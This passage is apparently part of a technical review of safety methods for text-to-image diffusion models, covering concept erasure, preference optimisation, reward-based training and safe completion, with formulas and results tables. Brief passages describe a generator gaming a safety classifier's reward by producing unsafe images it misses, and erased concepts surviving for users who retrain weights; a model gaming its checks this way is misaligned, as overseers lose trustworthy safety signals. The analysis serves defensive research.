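$$\gamma = \mu\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. It is 0 where the prompt does not seem to lead towards the unwanted content and at most 1 elsewhere, so most of a harmless picture should stay unchanged. In most settings, the correction starts only after several denoising steps, once the composition has formed.

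To test this, Schramowski and colleagues collected the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues later used. Classifiers flagged 39% of the unmodified model's images as inappropriate. The four strength settings reduced that to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The classifiers' false-alarm rate was about 9%, so little inappropriate material may have remained at the strongest setting. Only 1.5% of the prompts contained toxic language, so a list of forbidden words would have missed nearly all of them.

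The developer can revise the unwanted text at any time. But the correction is part of the software that runs the model, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

### Training the guidance into the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains a similar correction into the network. It aims to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

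$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The strength $\eta$ is usually 1. At that value, an image with a 90% probability of showing the concept becomes nine times less likely relative to one with a 10% probability.

Training needs only the concept's name and no pictures. The model being trained partly denoises an image from that name. A frozen copy of the original, $\theta^*$, then estimates the remaining noise twice, with the name and without it. The two estimates give the training target:

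$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared difference between this target and the trained model's own estimate for the name. Suppose the frozen copy's estimate for one number is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. At $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The trained model starts at 0.5, so its initial error on this number is 0.6² = 0.36, and training moves it towards −0.1. If it gets there and the estimate without a prompt stays at 0.2, a request for the concept at a guidance scale of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7, compared with 1.1 from the original model. Guidance normally strengthens whatever the user asks for, but here it pushes the picture further away from the concept.

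The choice of layers to train determines how far the erasure spreads. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style this way, it disappeared mainly from images whose prompts named him. ESD-u trains the other layers, and it also removed traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. The researchers recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, since a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity.

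ESD-u also damaged subjects it was not meant to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one kind of object erased, and ran a classifier on their pictures. On average, recognition of the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing "French horn" reduced recognition of the other nine to 49%. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures. Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

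Removing a concept is difficult partly because the target specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reported that ESD tends to turn an erased concept into something completely unrelated. Many later methods use a harmless substitute, called an anchor, such as "a man" for a particular actor.

### Solving for new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did without training. In a cross-attention layer, two matrices convert the text encoder's output for a word, its embedding $c$, into numbers that the image layers use. The "key" matrix helps determine which regions of the picture the word affects, and the "value" matrix determines what it contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

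$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers the concepts to erase, $E$. It gives each of them the old output of a substitute $c_i^*$, which is "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum covers a list of concepts to preserve, $P$, and keeps their outputs where they were. Because this is a least-squares problem, its solution is a single formula, which takes less than a minute to apply:

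$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings point in enough different directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term that guarantees the inverse exists and also helps preserve concepts in general.

A toy example shows that the formula can protect a listed concept while changing a related one that isn't listed. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and $W_{\text{old}}$ is the single row (2, 1). The concept to erase is (1, 0), with a target output of 0, and the concept to preserve is (0, 1), with an output of 1. The solution $W$ = (0, 1) meets both requirements exactly. But for a related concept on neither list, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the output falls from 2.2 to 0.6. If the developer adds this concept to the preserved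 list, there are three requirements but only two numbers to adjust, and the best compromise is (0.64, 1.48). The erased concept then gives 0.64 instead of 0, and the related one gives 1.4 instead of 2.2. Real matrices are far larger, but they can also satisfy only a limited number of independent requirements.

Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000, preserving the rest, and found a limit to how many they could erase without badly damaging the model. With 100 erased, the model's CLIPScore on ordinary captions was 30.1, close to the original 31.3, and its FID was 15.1 against 14.5. With 500 erased, CLIPScore fell to 21.1 and FID rose to 72.4, which means the model had become much worse at generating images of any kind.

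Published success rates for these methods vary considerably between papers. ESD-u removed 83% of nudity in the paper that introduced it but 64% in the UCE paper, where UCE removed 49%. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE removed 66% and a version of ESD removed 49%. The studies probably used different layers or settings, so a single percentage is a poor measure of a method.

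### Retraining the text encoder

Another family of methods leaves the denoising network alone and changes how the generator encodes the prompt. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) argues that this should do less damage. The denoising network generates every image, so it is hard to change how it handles unsafe prompts without also changing how it handles safe ones. The text encoder gives each prompt its own embedding, so a developer can try to change the embeddings of unsafe prompts while keeping those of safe prompts, and therefore their images, the same.

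Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, applied this idea to CLIP. They assembled 165,000 groups of four items, each with a safe caption and picture and an unsafe caption and picture of similar meaning. Two of their losses move unsafe items towards their safe counterparts, and two hold safe items in place. For the text encoder $T$ and its frozen original $T_0$, the aims are

$$T(\text{unsafe caption}) \approx T_0(\text{safe counterpart}), \qquad T(\text{safe caption}) \approx T_0(\text{safe caption})$$

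Keeping the safe items in place also lets a generator trained with the original CLIP use the new encoder without further training. Friedrich and colleagues tested this encoder, SafeCLIP.

SafeText does not specify where an unsafe prompt should go. Its loss is

$$L = L_u - \lambda L_e$$

where $L_u$ is the average distance that safe prompts have moved from their original embeddings, $L_e$ is the same for unsafe prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Minimising $L$ keeps the first distance small and makes the second large. Hu and colleagues trained on 30,000 prompts of each kind and tested only nudity, counting exposed body parts before and after. SafeText removed about 99% on all four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, compared with 80–87% for ESD. Two of the sets held prompts from prompt-sharing websites, and two held captions that a model had written for sexual images. One of the sets came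 from the same website as the training prompts, but the other three did not. The result is impressive for nudity, though an embedding that has merely moved far away need not produce a picture related to the request.

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeR-CLIP* that Safe-CLIP disrupts what CLIP has learned about other things by forcing unsafe concepts towards predefined targets. Redirecting each concept to the closest safe alternative instead recovered up to 8.0% in accuracy on classification tasks for which the model had no specific training. All these methods also place the protection in one separable component, so it is easier to remove than a change to the denoising network.

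### A concept is broader than its name

Recent work has mostly examined what happens when a developer identifies a concept by a word or two. Pham and colleagues point out that people can describe Barack Obama without naming him, so training on his name alone covers only some of the prompts that produce his face. Erasing a concept by name can also damage related concepts. For example, the embeddings of "man" and "woman" overlap strongly, since both involve faces and bodies, and erasing one makes the model worse at the other.

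Their remedy, diversified unlearning, replaces the bare name with a set of prompts that place it in ordinary situations. The model learns to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as "a man waving", rather than just "Henry Cavill" as "a man", and so on for about 20 situations. Because waving appears in both prompts, the training doesn't push the model to forget it. This approach caused severe forgetting in methods that edit attention directly, such as UCE. For those methods, Pham and colleagues instead blended a very small amount of other embeddings into the name's embedding.

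They used five erasure methods to remove ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion, running each method with the bare name and with the diversified version. A vision-language model rated how closely faces in the images resembled the real people, and the table gives these ratings out of 100. Scores should be low for the erased celebrities and high for 15 others whom the model should still be able to draw. AP, AGE and ACE are methods from 2024 and later.

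| Method | Erased celebrities: name only | Erased celebrities: diversified | Other celebrities: name only | Other celebrities: diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Diversified prompts improved erasure for every method. They helped preserve the other celebrities for three of the five methods, most of all AP, but worsened preservation for UCE. (AGE has 12.59 in both diversified columns, which may be a copying error.) The gains were less uniform on other subjects. Nudity detections fell from 377 to 212 for ESD but rose from 39 to 49 for ACE, which was already the most effective method. Diversified prompts also made UCE worse at erasing the video-game character Mario. Longer descriptions didn't always help either, because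 a prompt full of scenery and other people weakens the signal about the person to be erased.

The same experiments suggest how much multiple removals interfere with one another. When Pham and colleagues erased only Mario, by name, other characters scored between 71 and 95 out of 100, but when they erased ten celebrities, other celebrities scored between 7 and 77. This is not a controlled comparison, because one test used characters and the other used celebrities, but it agrees with the decline that UCE showed between 100 and 500 artists.

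Broad policy categories are harder to erase from a model than individual people are. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave the erasure methods ESD-u and UCE only seven category names, such as "hate" and "violence", and tested them on prompts covering hundreds of specific harmful concepts. Classifiers flagged 51% of the images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, 52% after ESD-u and 50% after UCE. A strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 31%. The test favoured Lei and colleagues' own method, which they trained on the detailed concepts, but it still shows that erasing a category name such as "violence" does little to prevent violent images.

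Another gap is the text that models write inside images. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that ESD failed to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from writing offensive text, and that stronger training also garbled harmless text.

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives, and the methods do not automatically transfer to other models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss rewritten for velocities, so the incompatibility applies to the original code. It also describes a method that removes a concept's direction from the flow without training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) considers UCE usable wherever a model has linear cross-attention matrices. MACE, which trains an adapter for each concept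 and can erase up to 100, depends on diffusion's denoising schedule, so the paper rules it out for autoregressive models.

### Deletion or disconnection

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD permanently removes a concept from a model's weights, and that even users who have the weights cannot circumvent the removal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes concepts erased with ESD as irrecoverable. The opposing view is that erasure usually disconnects certain words from the concept but leaves the network able to generate it.

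For several methods, the design alone largely shows whether they delete a concept. Safe-CLIP and SafeText don't change the denoising network, so any ability it had to draw naked bodies remains. Poppi and colleagues describe Safe-CLIP's aim as "unlearning the linkage" between unsafe items and unsafe regions of the embedding space. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers through which the prompt affects the image. ESD-u more plausibly deletes concepts, because it changes layers that help draw an object whether or not the prompt names it. Yet the churches without crosses suggest that ESD-u may remove a concept's most distinctive features and leave the rest.

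Pham and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates "avoidance", which steers the model towards something else, from "destruction", which makes the concept itself less likely. They suspect that many name-based methods achieve only avoidance. In their tests, a model edited with AP no longer produced recognisable pictures of the erased celebrities in ordinary use. When they tried to recover those faces, the resemblance score rose to 39.6, compared with 14.9 for the diversified version. They take this as a sign that diversified unlearning comes closer to destruction. But 14.9 is more than twice the diversified version's score on ordinary prompts (6.1), so some knowledge of the faces had probably survived there too.

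Recovering a removed concept even once shows that the model still contained it, whereas a failed attempt shows only that the attempt didn't work. A stricter test would compare the edited model with one that never learned the concept. Rajan and colleagues came close to this with their removable branches. They found that separating restricted classes after training left more of those classes' visual variety in the model than separating them from the start.

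Who holds the weights determines how much it matters whether fine-tuning has removed a concept or only disconnected it from prompts. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls which text encoder and layers each prompt passes through, so disconnecting the concept may be enough, provided this covers the ways people actually phrase their requests. Someone who downloads the weights can train them further, and a model that can still draw the concept only has to relearn when to draw it.

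## The case for training the model to prefer safe outputs

A content policy covers hundreds of subjects, and erasure methods work poorly on that many. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD-u and UCE on suppressing 723 harmful concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and all three failed. Preference optimisation instead teaches the model the policy through thousands of examples, each pairing a violation with an acceptable image.

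Pairing an unsafe picture with an acceptable one shows the model what to draw instead, which erasure often does not. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun et al., 2024) gives the example of a picture of a naked woman in a forest. A model that only learns to avoid this picture may get worse at drawing women and forests. If it also trains on the same scene with the woman dressed, the difference between the two pictures shows it what to unlearn.

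### From preferences to a loss

Most of this work builds on Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues adapted in 2023 from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models. The derivation, as Park and colleagues present it, starts by giving every image $x$ a reward $r(x)$, which is higher for better images. The probability that a judge prefers image $x^+$ to image $x^-$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

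$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\left(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\right)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

The developer wants high rewards from a model that still resembles the original. Training should therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the statistical distance (the KL divergence) between the trained model and a frozen copy of the original, the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

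$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\left(r(x)/\beta\right)$$

The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each image and raises or lowers it according to the reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{constant}$$

An image's reward therefore depends on how much more likely the trained model is to generate it than the reference model is. The developer can substitute this expression into the first formula, where the constant cancels, and train directly on pairs without a separate reward model.

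One obstacle remains for diffusion models. Many denoising paths lead to the same image, so nobody can compute its exact probability. Diffusion-DPO uses the noise-prediction error as a substitute, since a network that accurately estimates the noise in a noisy copy of an image treats that image as likely. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the trained model's squared error on an image and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's. The loss for one pair is

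$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[(e_\theta(x^+) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)) - (e_\theta(x^-) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on the safe image and 0.080 on the unsafe one. The trained model starts as an identical copy, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, its errors are 0.099 and 0.081, so the bracket is −0.001 − 0.001 = −0.002. With $\beta = 500$, the sigmoid's input is 1 and its output is 0.731, so the loss falls to 0.313.

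With $\beta = 2000$, the same small change gives a loss of only 0.018, so further training on the pair changes the model little. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. Park and colleagues tried values from 100 to 2,000.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two changes, which is a weakness. If the errors had risen to 0.101 on the safe image and 0.083 on the unsafe one, the bracket would also be −0.002 and the loss would be the same, even though the model would have become worse at both images. Most safety versions of the method add something to prevent this.

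### Pairs that differ only in the unsafe part

Park and colleagues' method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), depends on closely matched pairs of unsafe and safe images. Replacing "naked" with "dressed" in a prompt often changes the person and background too, so the researchers instead add a moderate amount of noise to the unsafe image and denoise it with guidance away from nudity and towards clothing. The noise hides the details but not the layout, so the new image keeps the pose and setting.

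They trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the cross-attention layers unchanged, so that the result would depend as little as possible on how a user words a prompt. ESD-x and UCE, by contrast, change only those layers. They also added a second loss term that keeps the model's output on pure noise the same as before. Without this term, the model's pictures for ordinary captions became unrecognisable at low values of $\beta$.

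Park and colleagues compared DUO with ESD, UCE and SPM, an erasure method that uses very small adapters. Under every adversarial test, close to 90% of DUO's images contained no nudity, and DUO preserved the model's other pictures about as well as SPM did. On ordinary captions, DUO's FID was 13.6, compared with 13.5 for the original model.

Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. A single adapter could not cover it, so Park and colleagues trained four, for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and merged them. The defence was still less complete, and the trade-off with image quality was steeper. Lowering $\beta$ from 1,000 to 500 raised FID from 13.4 to 18.3. They also warn that the method may affect harmless subjects that look very similar to unsafe ones.

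### Hundreds of concepts at once

AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues first called SafetyDPO, applies the same loss to a whole content policy. Its dataset, CoProV2, covers 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal content. For each concept, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and then rewrites it without the concept, changing as little else as possible. The image generator to be trained then makes an image from each prompt. This produced 23,690 pairs without human labelling, 8,000 of them for testing.

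The model trains on each pair twice, learning to prefer the safe image both when given the unsafe prompt and when given the safe one. The second use is meant to keep the model following harmless requests. Without it, 16% of the images for unsafe prompts were inappropriate, compared with 7% for the full method, and images matched ordinary captions less well.

Whether an object is dangerous depends on the scene. A knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a picture of an assault. Liu and colleagues thought one adapter might not handle so much variety well, so they trained a separate one, a "safety expert", for each category. To merge them, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through every expert and, for each position in the network, used the expert that most often responded most strongly there.

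The table shows the share of images that two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, flagged as inappropriate. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 detects inappropriate content in general. I2P is the set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, and UD is a set of 932 prompts written by people.

| Model | CoProV2 | I2P | UD | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
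| with Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| with ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| with UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 35% | 55% | 70.5 | 35.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 17% | 72.0 | 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 47% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

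The comparison with the older methods is uneven. Those methods had collapsed on the full list, so Liu and colleagues gave them only the seven category names, while AlignGuard learned from thousands of detailed pairs. But the ability to use that much detail is also the practical argument for preference training.

Another of their experiments tested whether a model should learn a safe alternative or simply a refusal. When they replaced the safe image in each training pair with a black image, 21% of the trained model's images were inappropriate, compared with 16% when they used the unsafe image with a warning sign over it and 7% when they used a matching safe picture. The warning sign did slightly less damage to ordinary images, but overall the results favour teaching the model a safe alternative.

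The evidence for separate experts is weaker. The merged adapter did best in every category, with 4% to 9% of images flagged, compared with 16% to 22% for one adapter trained on everything. But the hate expert reduced sexual images to 11%, while the expert trained on sexual images reduced them only to 16%, so the experts are evidently not very specialised. The effect of dataset size is also erratic. Training on a tenth of the data left 10% of images flagged, training on half left 17% and training on all of it left 7%. Liu and colleagues read this as a benefit of more data, but it could also mean that results vary considerably between training runs.

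### Weighing quality against harm

A model that learns only from safe and unsafe labels may become safer but worse in every other respect. *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu et al., 2025) illustrates this with Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a Renaissance painting of a nude. A safety-trained model asked for such a picture may return a poor image that ignores the request, because its training did not reward artistic value.

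Their method, T2I-SPO (SC-DPO in an earlier version), gives every training image two scores. An existing model of human preferences supplies the quality score $R$. A new model supplies the safety cost $C$, which is positive for harmful images and negative for safe ones. Ruan and colleagues trained the cost model on about 90,000 pairs for which GPT-4o had judged which image was more harmful. The combined reward is

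$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda C, \qquad \lambda = 0.15$$

In each pair, the image with the higher combined reward becomes the preferred one, and training continues with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The training set has 8,265 pairs of harmful and safe images and 2,495 pairs of safe images that differ in quality.

This formula allows quality to outweigh safety. Suppose the harmful image has a quality of 20 and a cost of 4, and the safe one has a quality of 19 and a cost of −8. Their rewards are 20 − 0.6 = 19.4 and 19 + 1.2 = 20.2, so the model would learn to prefer the safe image. If the safe image had a quality of 18, its reward would be 19.2, and the model would learn to prefer the harmful one. That may be reasonable for a nude painting, but for material that a policy forbids absolutely, a developer would need a much larger $\lambda$ or a separate rule.

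Ruan and colleagues compared their method with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of these was RECE, an erasure method that, like UCE, edits weights with a formula. The table gives the share of inappropriate images on two sets of sexual prompts and on all seven categories of I2P.

| Method | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56K, sexual | I2P, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 57.1% | 35.5% |
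| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 11.9% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| ESD-u | 5.1% | 14.1% | 21.3% |
| UCE | 5.8% | 14.7% | 24.2% |
| RECE | 4.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% |
| AlignGuard | 10.5% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| T2I-SPO | 4.4% | 13.7% | 17.1% |

On sexual content, erasure does about as well as T2I-SPO and better than AlignGuard, but across all seven categories, both preference methods beat every erasure method. This is some of the best evidence that preference training suits a broad policy, particularly because Ruan and colleagues had no stake in AlignGuard's success. Their figure for AlignGuard (13.2%) is also close to the 11% that Liu and colleagues reported. However, the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which involves no training, came within two points of T2I-SPO.

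T2I-SPO scores best on both I2P tests under Ruan and colleagues' own safety cost model, though UCE and ESD-u do slightly better on NSFW-56K. These scores are weaker evidence because the same cost model labelled T2I-SPO's training data.

### Hateful images

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering training data had little measurable effect on hateful images, so hate is a useful test for preference training. *DETONATE*, by Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues, introduces a dataset of about 100,000 pairs of hateful and non-hateful images. The researchers took about 25,000 prompts from collections of hate speech about race, gender and disability, used several models to generate ten images for each prompt, and built the pairs with the help of vision-language models and human reviewers.

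The study tested SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on these pairs lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.31 to 0.19 on one model and from 0.28 to 0.17 on the other. The study's own extension, which also rewards images whose embeddings are close to the prompt's, lowered the scores to 0.12 and 0.11. Preference training can therefore reduce at least some hateful imagery. However, the reviewers labelled only images that were offensive even without knowledge of the prompt, so the study didn't test hate that depends on context, which is the hardest kind to filter.

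### Training against a reward

Preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so they become less representative of the model's outputs as the model changes. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeDiffusion-R1* for online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new images throughout training and a reward function scores them.

The training algorithm generates several images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the denoising steps that led to the images with above-average rewards. Another prompt with rewards of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 would produce the same three values, so prompts with high rewards don't dominate training.

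The usual reward, how well an image matches its prompt, would make matters worse here, because the best match for an unsafe prompt is an unsafe image. Kumar and colleagues therefore change the prompt's embedding before scoring. They average the embeddings of some safe descriptions and of some unsafe ones, and take the direction $v$ from the unsafe average to the safe one. For an unsafe prompt with embedding $z_T$ and an image with embedding $z_I$, the reward is

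$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, of which the second measures safety, so $v$ = (0, 1). An unsafe prompt has the embedding (0.6, −0.8). With $\alpha = 1$, the shifted embedding is (0.6, 0.2), or about (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling to length 1. An image that follows the prompt exactly would have scored 1 before the shift and now scores 0.32. An image of the same subject at (0.95, 0.32) goes from 0.32 to 1.

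Kumar and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 to prefer safe outputs reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.1%, and nudity detections from 646 to 15. The model's score on a test of combining several objects and attributes rose from 42% to 48%, so the reward also seems to have taught it to follow harmless prompts better.

### Generators that need only a few steps

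Many products use distilled generators, which produce an image in two to eight steps. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that one distilled model produced more nudity than the model it was distilled from. A developer could make the original model safe and distil it again, but distillation sometimes removes the effects of safety training, and one published distillation took 36 hours on 72 GPUs. Patel and colleagues instead train the distilled model directly, which takes about 15 minutes on one GPU.

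Patel and colleagues argue that the Diffusion-DPO loss fits some distilled models badly. In an ordinary diffusion model, a smaller error in the noise estimate means a smaller error in the predicted picture. These distilled models calculate the picture differently, which breaks this link, and they settle on a composition almost immediately. Patel and colleagues replace the noise error with a consistency error, which is the difference between the finished pictures that the model predicts from two neighbouring noise levels. These models learn to keep that difference small, so the new loss rewards consistency on safe images and penalises it on unsafe ones.

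The results only partly support the claim that older losses transfer poorly. On prompts meant to elicit nudity, Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard still removed 89% to 98% of detections from two distilled models, compared with 96% and 99% for the new method. The difference was clearer when removing a specific person. After each method removed Angelina Jolie from one model, a classifier still recognised other celebrities in 9% of pictures with Diffusion-DPO, 26% with DUO, 33% with AlignGuard and 55% with the new method, compared with 68% before training.

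Patel and colleagues also point out that preference training in general is limited by its need for a preferred image to pair with each unwanted one. A naked person has an obvious safe counterpart, but an ordinary object such as a golf ball doesn't. To remove ordinary objects, they had to drop the preferred image from the loss, which makes the method more like erasure.

In *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train few-step generators using rewards, one of which comes from a detector of sexual and other unsafe images. As in the derivation of DPO, their target is the reference model's distribution with high-reward images made more likely. Their method needs only samples from the generator and the reference model. It generates a batch and works out how each image should change to score higher, stay close to the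 reference model's images and remain distinct from the rest of the batch. The generator then learns to produce the changed images directly. They applied the method to SANA-Sprint, a fast generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images.

### When the score improves but safety does not

A generator earns the same reward from a safety classifier whether it draws fewer unsafe images or draws unsafe images that the classifier misses. Lee and colleagues note that methods that only maximise a reward often over-optimise it, so images become worse and less varied while the score keeps rising. Keeping the generator close to a reference model limits this, but the classifier still misses the same kinds of unsafe images.

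Offensive words written inside an image are one such blind spot. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* reports that a detector of unsafe visual scenes flagged only 6% to 16% of images generated from prompts for such words, depending on the generator. The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion flagged 27% to 46%, and software that read the text and passed it to a toxicity classifier caught 50% to 91%. Some of the missed images may not have contained a legible word, but people could read the offensive word in some that the text-reading software rated harmless. Training a generator against the visual detector would do little to stop it from writing slurs.

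Kaippilly Mana and colleagues also propose an index of how clearly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe cases. They reason that a model without this separation has only learned to look safe. After Diffusion-DPO training, the index rose from 0.22 to 0.28 on one model and from 0.20 to 0.30 on the other. But the toxicity score also improved, so these figures don't show that the index would detect a model that only looks safe.

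### Offensive words inside images

Safety methods designed for visual content also fail to stop image generators from writing offensive words. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark built from 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless replacement, and 218 prompts, such as one for a panda holding a sign. Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, FLUX and DeepFloyd IF all wrote the offensive words in their images.

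The metric was the number of characters one would have to change to turn the closest text in the image into the requested word. Successful training should raise this number for offensive words and leave it unchanged for harmless ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, AURA, a method that dampens the parts of a language model responsible for toxic text, raised it by 2.6 for offensive words and 2.2 for harmless ones, so it mostly made the model worse at spelling. Safe-CLIP had the same problem.

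The researchers then fine-tuned the generators on pairs of images that were nearly identical except for the word. Given the prompt with the offensive word, the model learned to draw the version with the harmless one. This is ordinary supervised training, since nothing in the loss pushes the model away from the offensive image, but like DUO, it relies on closely matched pairs. They trained only the few attention layers that render text. When they trained all the attention layers of this type in Stable Diffusion 3, the number for offensive words rose by only 0.5.

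With the selected layers, it rose by 3.6 for offensive words and 2.1 for harmless ones. In a user study, the share of offensive words that people recognised fell from 79% to 27%. The share of harmless words they could read also fell, from 83% to 55%, which few companies would accept in a product that makes posters or menus.

### Safe completion in generators that reason

Researchers tested most of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, SDXL and related distilled models. Current commercial generators are larger, and several generate a text plan before the image. Outsiders cannot fine-tune a model whose weights are private, so it is uncertain how well the published results apply to these products. The loss should also work for flow models, given the equivalence that Esser and colleagues showed, but the work on few-step generators suggests that changing how a model generates images can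 change the side effects.

With planning, a generator can apply the same idea at an earlier stage. AlignGuard already teaches a form of safe completion by training the model to answer an unsafe prompt with a similar safe picture. But the model learns this visually, from thousands of examples, and cannot consider why someone wants the picture. A generator that reasons can work out in words which part of a request breaks the policy and plan a picture without that part. For a request for a gruesome battle, it might plan the same battle from a distance, with no visible wounds. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to do this.

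A developer could also train this behaviour with preference pairs that compare two plans instead of two pictures. Reviewers can read plans, and a written policy applies to them more directly than to pixels. A plan can also include context, such as whether a hateful symbol is for a history lesson.

Safe completion doesn't suit every request. If someone asks for a sexual picture of a named person, a fully clothed picture may still be used to harass that person, and a refusal is clearer. Silently substituting a safer picture can also mislead users with legitimate purposes, who may think the model can't make what they asked for and not realise that it has applied a rule. And a harmless plan doesn't guarantee a harmless picture, because the component that draws the picture may add nudity or gore that wasn't in the plan.

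## The case for checking requests and outputs outside the model

One argument for putting a safety stack around the generator is that if the generator adds nudity or gore to a picture it planned as harmless, only a check on the finished picture can catch it. Data filtering, concept erasure and preference training change how likely the model is to draw something forbidden, but none of them checks the image a user is about to receive.

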